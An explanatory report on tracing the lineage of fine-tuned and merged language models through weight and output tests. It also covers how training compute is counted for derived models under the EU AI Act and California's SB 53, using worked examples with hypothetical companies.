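The standard deviation of each matrix rises by only about 1%, and the rescaling removes this effect if the rise is equal in every layer. No singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of the change. The much smaller changes from DPO and reinforcement learning would leave the cosine similarity above 0.999999.

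Quantization has a similarly small effect on this measure. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with the original and got a cosine similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

Longer training and architecture changes are harder tests. Yoon and colleagues found that the layer curves of Qwen-1.8B were still visible after its developer converted it into a *mixture of experts*, a design that sends each piece of text through only some parts of the model. They warn that their method may be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion weights.

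### The Pangu dispute

A 2025 dispute shows why a similarity score is hard to interpret without a background distribution, the scores of many pairs of unrelated models. On 30 June, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July, Yoon and colleagues, writing as HonestAGI, posted a comparison of Pangu's layer curves with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, and averaged 0.927. They concluded that Huawei had probably built Pangu by expanding the Qwen model and training it further.

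A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence of shared lineage than it may seem, because unrelated models can also score well above zero on this measure. Among the twelve models Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. One likely reason is that the spread of weights follows broadly similar trends from the first layer to the last in many models. So a correlation of 0.6 between layer curves would be unremarkable, but a cosine similarity of 0.6 would be strong evidence of shared weights.

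Pangu's score is clearly above the usual range. The margin is smaller against pairs within the Qwen family, which scored between 0.4 and 0.9. Yoon and colleagues attribute that range to variation among models with shared training methods and infrastructure. If shared methods alone can produce 0.9, the best comparison for Pangu would be a large set of independently trained models with similar designs and training methods, but twelve models include few such pairs.

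The paper also cites Pangu, which Huawei says it trained on 13 trillion tokens, as evidence that the fingerprint survives very long training. This argument is circular, because Pangu is evidence of this only if it started from Qwen.

Huawei denied the claim on 5 July. The Star (2025), in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, quoted Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu independently. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Reused code would explain the notice even if no weights were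 copied.

The accusers' repository later went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. The published evidence shows that the two models' layer curves are unusually similar, but it doesn't show why.

### Testing a claimed parent through outputs

An auditor who has only API access to a model cannot measure its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the model's answers. It includes its own background distribution in the form of *control models*, which have similar abilities to the claimed parent but are not ancestors of the model under test. The test works as follows:

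1. The auditor draws a set of random short prompts with no obvious next word.
2. Each model receives every prompt, and the auditor records the first token of its answer.
3. The auditor calculates how often the suspect model agrees with the claimed parent and with each control model.
4. A statistical test checks whether agreement with the parent is higher than agreement with each control by more than chance would explain. The auditor accepts the claim only if the parent beats all of them.

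Suppose Larkfield wants to check that Alder-8B-Med really descends from Alder-8B. It sends 3,000 prompts and finds that the two models agree on 50% of them, while the closest control model agrees with Alder-8B-Med on 46%. The standard test statistic divides the difference by its expected random variation:

z = (0.50 − 0.46) / √(2 × 0.48 × 0.52 / 3,000) ≈ 3.1.

If the two rates were equal, a value this high would occur by chance in about one test in a thousand. With 500 prompts, the same percentages would give z ≈ 1.3, which would occur by chance in about one test in ten, so Larkfield could not accept the claim. The test also uses stricter thresholds when there are several control models, because more comparisons make a false positive more likely.

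Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on two Hugging Face collections totaling over 600 models. The larger models had between one and four billion weights, and the smaller ones fewer than one billion. In the main experiment, the tester had no claimed parent to check and had to choose a parent from the whole collection. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

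| Prompts per model | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Using more prompts finds more parents but also produces more false matches, because a large sample can detect small similarities, some of which come from similar training data rather than descent. The usual 5% significance level does not protect against these false matches, since it covers only chance in the choice of prompts.

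The true parent agreed with the derived model more often than any other candidate did in 93% of cases in the collection of larger models and 89% in the collection of smaller ones. In the remaining cases, a bigger sample would not have helped, because another model was more similar to the derived model.

The choice of control models has a large effect on precision. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and to below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models. Two independent medical models may agree often because they cover the same subject, so Larkfield would need other medical models among its controls.

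Checking a record is easier than searching for an unknown parent, because the record already lists a candidate. When the test checked a known candidate, recall stayed about the same and precision was very close to 100%. A positive result is therefore good evidence for a lineage entry, but a negative result is weaker evidence against one because the test missed 10–20% of true parents. The experiments used downloaded models with up to four billion weights, so the error rates may not apply to large hosted models with system prompts and filters.

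### modelDNA: a tool that can decline to answer

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 to make weight comparisons routine. It takes the name of a model on Hugging Face, compares the model's weights with stored fingerprints of 37 base models, and returns a result in about two minutes on an ordinary computer.

The tool reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix, or about 524,000 weights per matrix. It calculates the positions of these blocks from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100–300 MB instead of the whole model, which is about 15 GB. The sample is large enough to estimate the cosine similarity of the full matrices closely.

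modelDNA combines four kinds of evidence: layer curves, cosine similarity, singular values, and a comparison of the small lists of scaling factors and offsets that each layer also contains. A statistical model turns these into a probability that one model descends from the other. If one measurement is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, so missing data cannot create a match.

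Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst error, and they designed the tool to abstain when the evidence is unclear. It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or higher. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If two base models from the same family both match with probabilities within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. It flags a record as inconsistent only when the card names a parent that does not fit the weights, never because the field is blank.

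To test the tool, they chose 15 models whose parents they could confirm from technical reports, release notes and similar documents, which are more reliable than the base_model field. They did not expect the tool to resolve two of these, a model with added layers and one in an unsupported compressed format. The other 13, each matched with its parent, were the true pairs. The 107 hard negatives paired these models, and the candidate parents themselves, with base models from other families.

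| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| True parent ranked first among eight candidates | 13 of 13 |
| False matches at the 0.90 threshold | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest probability for a true pair | 0.94 |
| Highest probability for a negative pair | 0.66 |

The tool's ranking was perfect, but some of its labels were wrong. It classed Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a light fine-tune, as a quantized copy because its cosine similarity to its parent was 0.9998. The paper also describes the uncertain range between 0.50 and 0.90 as empty on this data, although the highest-scoring unrelated pair falls inside it. Under the tool's rules, that pair would count as suggestive rather than a clear non-match.

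A benchmark this small leaves a lot of room for error. If all the pairs were independent, zero false matches in 107 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-match rate of up to 2.8% per comparison, and 13 correct results out of 13 with finding the true parent as little as 79% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs share models. At a false-match rate of 2.8%, a model unrelated to all 37 reference models would get about one false match per scan. Nothing suggests that modelDNA performs that badly, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

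Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as "no errors at this scale". It is good evidence that the tool can tell well-documented descendants of one family from models of another. It is weaker evidence that the tool can rule out a wrong parent from the right family, because they excluded those pairs from the negatives on the grounds that the models really are related. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores for another weight-based method on 60 true pairs and 90 negatives. By the same calculation, this is compatible with a false-match rate of up to 3.3%. For now, a match from either method is a sound reason to ask a developer about a missing parent, but not enough to correct a public record without further checks.

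### Working out what went into a merge

A merged model can match several bases or none convincingly, so a list of pairwise scores doesn't describe it well. modelDNA can go further and estimate how much each parent contributed. Most merging methods produce weights that are close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. Because the tool samples every model at the same positions, the samples follow the same average:

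**y** ≈ α₁**x**₁ + α₂**x**₂ + …, with α₁ + α₂ + … = 1.

Here **y** is the sample from the merged model, each **x** is a sample from a possible parent, and each α is that parent's share. The tool uses least squares, which means it chooses the shares that minimize the squared differences between the two sides.

The tool must require the shares to add up to one, because the parents of a merge usually descend from the same base model and have almost identical weights. Without this condition, very different combinations of shares can fit almost equally well. The condition lets the tool subtract one model's weights from both sides of the equation and work only with the differences that fine-tuning created. These differences usually point in unrelated directions, so the parents are easy to separate.

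### Example – Recovering the shares in Larkfield's merge

An auditor wants to know how Larkfield combined its claims-letter model with Alder-8B-Med. The table gives four weights from each model, but a real calculation would use hundreds of thousands. The merged values include small errors like those rounding can cause.

| Position | Alder-8B | Claims-letter model | Alder-8B-Med | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
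| 1 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.511 |
| 2 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.180 | −0.190 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

The two parents have a cosine similarity of more than 0.999, so the auditor works with differences. Let α be the claims-letter model's share, which makes the medical model's share 1 − α. Subtracting the medical model from the others gives:

- merged model minus medical model: **d** = (0.011, −0.010, 0.009, 0.010)
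- claims-letter model minus medical model: **e** = (0.020, −0.020, 0.020, 0.020)

The least-squares share is

α = (**d** · **e**) / (**e** · **e**) = 0.0008 / 0.0016 = 0.5.

The merge therefore contains equal shares of the two parents, as Larkfield's records state. This mixture is at a distance of 0.0014 from the merged model, compared with 0.0200 for either parent alone. This large reduction is the evidence that the model is a merge.

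Suppose the auditor doesn't know about Alder-8B-Med and tries only Alder-8B and the claims-letter model. The same calculation again gives shares of one half each. This recipe is wrong but plausible, and the only sign of the error is that the remaining distance is 0.0142, ten times as large as before.

### Tests on published merges

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges whose creators had published the recipe. The creator of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp had varied the two parents' shares from layer to layer. For the attention matrices, modelDNA's estimates of these shares had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values. For Monarch-7B, which has three parents, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

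The tool nevertheless did not label Monarch-7B a merge. It applies that label only if the mixture reduces the remaining error by at least 30% compared with the best single parent, and here the reduction was 22%. The merging method had added random variation, and two of the parents were very similar. With a lower threshold, the tool would have labeled Monarch-7B a merge, but the risk of misclassifying ordinary fine-tunes would also have increased, because adding an irrelevant second parent can reduce the error by about 25%.

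AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, shows the same problem as the auditor's incomplete list. When the candidates included Monarch-7B, the tool gave it a share of 1.000. When they included only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. It did not classify AlphaMonarch-7B as a merge, but someone who copied that share into a lineage record would have listed a grandparent as a parent.

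### Parents that the tests cannot identify

Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because a student model need not contain any of its teacher's weights. Output tests might reveal an unusual similarity between the two, but shared training data can also cause this. The lineage record of a distilled model still depends mainly on what the developer discloses.

Developers often fine-tune the same base model several times with slightly different settings, and the resulting models may be closer to one another than to their parent. A program that links each model to its nearest neighbour would then record a sibling as the parent. Similarity scores also cannot show which of two related models came first.

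Horwitz and colleagues use upload dates to help with both problems, since the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of the declared pairs they examined. They also assume that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41% of quantized models. With these and similar rules, their program recovered 79% of the links in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. Always guessing the most popular parent scored between 15% and 37%.

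These results are useful for suggesting missing entries, but 15–21% of the links were wrong. The researchers also took the correct answers from the base_model field, so any error there would affect the score. Upload dates are incomplete too. According to Laufer and colleagues, Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date.

A parent may also be missing from the models an auditor can compare against. modelDNA's 37 base models are a small fraction of the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, and companies hold many more models privately. A "no match" result therefore does not show that a developer trained a model from random weights. modelDNA returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, even though its developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48.

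Some methods give firmer statistical guarantees than a similarity score. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes tests that, under certain assumptions about training, give the exact probability of a result at least this strong if the two models were independent. These tests help when both models are available, but they cannot identify a parent that nobody has thought to test. None of these methods can rule out descent if a developer has deliberately disguised a model's origin.

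A lineage record should therefore state the evidence for each link. Larkfield's own logs document the claims-letter fine-tune, the merge and the quantization. The link from Alder-8B to Alder-8B-Med is only a claim on the other developer's five-line card until Larkfield tests it. If the weights match, Larkfield can add the result with the method, the date and the hashes of both models. It still would not know whether the developer went through an unpublished intermediate model, whose training compute would be missing from Larkfield's total.

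## Training-compute declarations after further training

Larkfield can update its model's compute entry without running any tests, because the total is the sum of the compute used in each training run. Two standard formulas give the amount for each run. Deciding which runs and operations to count is harder, and regulators and researchers disagree about it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

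The first formula is based on the model's design. For each token, a dense language model multiplies every parameter (another name for a weight) by a number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This process, called the forward pass, produces the prediction.

The backward pass then works out how to reduce the error. It needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that the signal can travel back to the layer before. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. Together the passes take about six operations per parameter per token:

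C ≈ 2PD + 2PD + 2PD = 6PD,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of parameters active for each token.

D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion. Repeats are common in fine-tuning, where the dataset is often small.

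The formula omits the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The European Commission recommends the formula for models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Practically every language model meets this condition, which probably should refer instead to the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. As a fraction of the formula's result, the omitted computation is roughly the input length divided by 12 times the width. For an eight-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096, it adds about 17% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 32,768, so a developer who fine-tunes on long documents should include it.

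The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, this gives about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

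Developers usually know the first three numbers from their bills and logs. Utilisation is harder to determine, and the 50% in the example is an assumption. Utilisation has to mean the share of peak arithmetic, because a chip can be busy all day while doing far less arithmetic than it could.

The two formulas can legitimately disagree because many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the hardware performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission does not require developers to count this recomputation.

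### Adapters and reinforcement learning

Training a LoRA adapter takes less compute than full fine-tuning because the base model's weights are frozen. The software still runs the forward pass through the whole model and sends the error signal back through its layers, but it skips calculating updates for the frozen weights. This leaves about four operations per parameter per token instead of six. The adapter's own weights need all six, but there are few of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter raises the figure from 4 to about 4.02.

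Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds these to the usual six for training, for a total of eight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten because its method also runs each answer through a frozen reference model. The paper applies that figure to every answer the model samples, including several answers to the same prompt.

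Grading can take little compute, for example when a short program checks a sum. If another language model grades the answers, it uses two operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table shows the compute needed to train an eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, with a 70-billion-parameter grader in the last row.

| Training method | Operations per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
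|---|---|---|
| Adapter | About 4 | 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning with a reference model | 10 | 8.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The same, with a large grader | 10, plus 2 per parameter of the grader | 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

In the last row, the grader accounts for almost two thirds of the total. A developer who reports only the size of the trained model and the number of tokens would leave out the grader's share.

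### Example – Larkfield adds up its runs

Alder-8B has eight billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Larkfield fine-tuned all the weights on 100 million tokens of claims letters:

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1 × 10<sup>8</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

The second run is 150,000 times smaller than the first. Rounded to two significant figures, the total is still 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

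Larkfield then merged this model with Alder-8B-Med. Suppose the other developer's medical run used 20 billion tokens, or 9.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. An employee who adds the totals for the two parents gets about 1.44 × 10<sup>24</sup>, twice the right answer, because both totals include the pretraining of Alder-8B. That pretraining happened once. The correct sum is

7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> + 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> + 9.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> ≈ 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

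The general rule is to list every training run in the model's lineage and add each one once. The employee therefore needs to know that the parents are siblings, which the lineage record should show. Double-counting could have legal consequences for a larger model. If two siblings share a base trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, counting that base twice would put their merge above the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, when its actual total is well below it.

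Larkfield doesn't know how many tokens the medical run used, but the run would have to exceed about 100 billion tokens to change the second significant figure of the compute total. Larkfield can publish 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> as an estimate and state beside it that it assumes the run was smaller than that.

### What counts in the European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission also treats training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Its July 2025 guidelines explain how to count training compute. They don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

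The guidelines contain two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means the operations that directly contribute to updating its parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, and for models that do, the developer uses a broader cumulative figure. As a general rule, this covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The European Commission gives these examples:

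| Include in the cumulative total | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training the models that went into a merge | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| Training the weights that a new model starts from | Training reward models that score answers |
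| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the declared training compute.

When a teacher model writes private training data for a student, the student's compute total has to include the compute used to write the data, but it need not include the compute used to train the teacher. For example, if a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens writes one billion tokens for a student, the student's total has to include the 2 × 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP used to write them, but can leave out the 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train the teacher.

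In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call leaving out a teacher model's training the distillation loophole. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek partly distilled into V3. They also credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version excludes teacher training.

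Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, does not appear in either list. It involves no training, so the compressed model keeps the original's total. Some developers continue training a model to recover accuracy lost in compression, and those operations count because they update the weights. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so training with 8-bit numbers does not halve the figure. However, a developer using the hardware formula has to enter the chip's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

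### The two-week notification

Under the AI Act, a provider (whoever develops a model and places it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before pretraining starts, since companies plan their computing budgets in advance. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life.

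Later training can therefore trigger the duty. If pretraining used 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the provider schedules a reinforcement learning run of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the two weeks begin once the provider knows the run will take the total past 10<sup>25</sup>, rather than when the run ends.

The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. The permitted error is up to 30% of the reported value, so a provider that reports 8.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> in good faith could have a model whose true total is 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission asks providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which matter most for reports between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, where the permitted error could put the true figure on the other side of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

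The threshold has not changed, and *Beyond Training* still listed it as in force in September 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

### The one-third test for other companies

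A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission applies this only to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Alder-8B, that threshold is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or five trillion tokens of full fine-tuning, and Larkfield used 100 million tokens.

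The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. With one absolute limit, a company could fine-tune a small model on far more data than a large one before becoming a provider.

Some modifiers do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. They use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
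|---|---|
| Alder-8B, known to have used 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Systemic risk, known to have used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

The fallback is usually stricter, because most models in each class used more than the minimum compute for that class. If nobody could estimate the compute for Alder-8B, the limit on modifying it would fall from five trillion tokens to about 690 billion. A later developer can therefore take on legal duties because the base model's card lacks a compute figure, when it would have had none if the card were accurate.

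A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must send its own notification.

### Why the original provider is treated differently

The one-third test never applies to the original provider. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include everything the provider or its contractors do to the model afterwards. It takes this view because a provider may fine-tune, merge, distil and compress its own models many times, with no obvious point at which one model ends and the next begins. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes this explicit.

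If a model's original provider increases the compute behind it by half, the provider still has one model, with a higher compute total and documentation it must update. An unrelated company that made the same increase would become the provider of a modified model. If the increase is 1%, the original provider has the same duties as before, while the unrelated company has none under this test.

It isn't always clear which company modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API without receiving the weights. The European Commission decides such cases individually and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

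### Example – Four companies each add 10%

Four unrelated companies modify Alder-8B in turn. Each starts from the previous company's model and adds 10% to its total compute.

| Company | Compute added (10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) | New total (10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) | All additions, as a share of Alder-8B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 7.92 | 10% |
| Second | 0.79 | 8.71 | 21% |
| Third | 0.87 | 9.58 | 33.1% |
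| Fourth | 0.96 | 10.54 | 46% |

After the fourth company's modification, the combined additions exceed a third of the original compute, but no single company has added close to a third. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and contain no instruction to add earlier modifications by others, so on a plain reading none of the four becomes a provider.

The same gap could appear at the systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a model is trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and three companies fine-tune it in turn, each adding 10% to the running total, the total reaches 1.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The original provider's version never reached the threshold, and the third company may not count as a provider, so it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still act, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and it can designate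 a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. But it would first have to know that the model existed, and each company would need accurate totals from the ones before it.

### California's definition

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count includes the original training run and any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" to an earlier model.

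The statute explicitly counts later training, and it counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. But it has no equivalent of the Commission's lists. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or merges, and it sets no margin of error, so two careful developers could reach different totals for the same model.

It also handles other companies' modifications differently. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on it to meet the definition. A company that uses a little compute to fine-tune someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside this wording, even though the model's total compute is above 10<sup>26</sup>. The definition has no one-third test to cover a company whose modification is large but uses less than 10<sup>26</sup>.

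### The Thomson declaration

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, published an unusually detailed compute declaration for a derived model. Their company, Thomson Reuters, started from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-397B and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. They applied the Commission's hardware formula to each stage, using a peak speed of 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for Nvidia's B200 chip. These are the figures for the larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large:

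| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Preference training (DPO), two runs | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Grading for the first stage | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
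| Grading for the second stage | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| **Total** | | **20.9** | | **4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>** |

This format is more useful than a single number because a reader can repeat the arithmetic, which is correct, and see that the stages add up to the three weeks of training described elsewhere in the paper. The grading rows also show compute that 6PD would miss, about 6% of the total.

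The utilisation figures are the weakest part. Chen and colleagues measured them on a smaller model and applied them to the larger one. The measurements for reinforcement learning varied widely: 35% plus or minus 16.5 points in the first stage, and 56% plus or minus 19 points in the second. If every stage were off by its full stated range in the same direction, the total would change by about 17%, within the Commission's 30% margin. The 17% does not account for any difference between the two models.

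The 85% for continued pretraining is also high compared with the 50% in the Commission's examples. The paper describes the 6PD formula as an independent cross-check but gives no result from it. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters for each token, so by that formula 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 2.5 trillion tokens. Comparing that with the number of tokens actually processed would quickly show whether 85% is right.

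A larger omission is the compute used to train the base model, Qwen. The Commission's cumulative total includes the training of any weights that a new model starts from, but Chen and colleagues leave Qwen's out of the 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> that they call "end-to-end" training compute. Their conclusion that the model is well below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is probably still right. Qwen's developer would have needed about 94 trillion tokens of pretraining to bring the combined total to 10<sup>25</sup>, and the largest token count among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion.

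The base figure also decides the one-third test, and with it Thomson Reuters' legal position. The declaration is precise about what the company did but omits this figure. Thomson Reuters' additions are less than a third of the original compute if Qwen's training used more than 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which corresponds to about 13.5 trillion tokens. If the company could not know or estimate Qwen's compute, it would have to use the fallback limit, which is 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if Qwen3.5-397B is not itself a systemic-risk model. Thomson-1.0-Large is about 14 times over that limit.

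### Why compute is a poor measure of change

The same paper shows how much a small run can alter a model. Before making Thomson, the researchers made Snowdon-1.0-Large, a version of Qwen3.5-397B with different values training. Training it took 5.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute used for Thomson. The main run used 64 chips for just under three hours.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon-1.0-Large |
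|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 |

The run met its neutrality goal, but two other safety scores fell sharply. A similar procedure on a smaller Qwen model lowered its adversarial-testing score only from 89.2 to 87.7. These are single comparisons without error ranges, but the differences of 17 to 34 points in the first run are hard to dismiss as noise. Nobody could have predicted them from the amount of compute. A registry that recorded only the model's new compute total would show almost no change, despite these shifts in its safety scores.

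The main argument for counting compute anyway is that a company can estimate it before training starts, from numbers it already has. Testing capabilities requires a finished model and agreement on which tests to use. The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, but chose it because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate easily.

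Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the compute figure. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which developers should face extra duties, since very capable models have generally needed a lot of it, but it is a bad way to decide whether a fine-tuned model's old safety results still hold. The one-third test comes close to mixing the two uses. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, which is plausible, but Snowdon shows that a far smaller one can too.

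### Proposals for counting modified and reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower cut-off for fine-tuning. They estimated that fine-tuning improves a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original compute, so they recommended that the United States count fine-tuning toward its threshold when it exceeds 15%. Their proposal concerned Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costing more than $10 million. That number of operations is 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the Commission's one-third.

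A 15% cut-off would catch more large modifications, but it would miss Snowdon and the four companies that each add 10%. It is also based on average performance, which can stay the same while safety behaviour changes.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest adjusting the total when a developer saves compute by reusing an older model. Distillation and similar methods may reduce compute by up to a factor of ten, so a model that used 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might count as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. For expanding a small model into a larger one, they estimate savings of 20 to 76%. An expanded model with a total of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> would count as 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so it could fall on either side of the European threshold. They acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The estimates are too uncertain to determine a company's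 legal status, but they are a good reason to record which earlier models a developer used.

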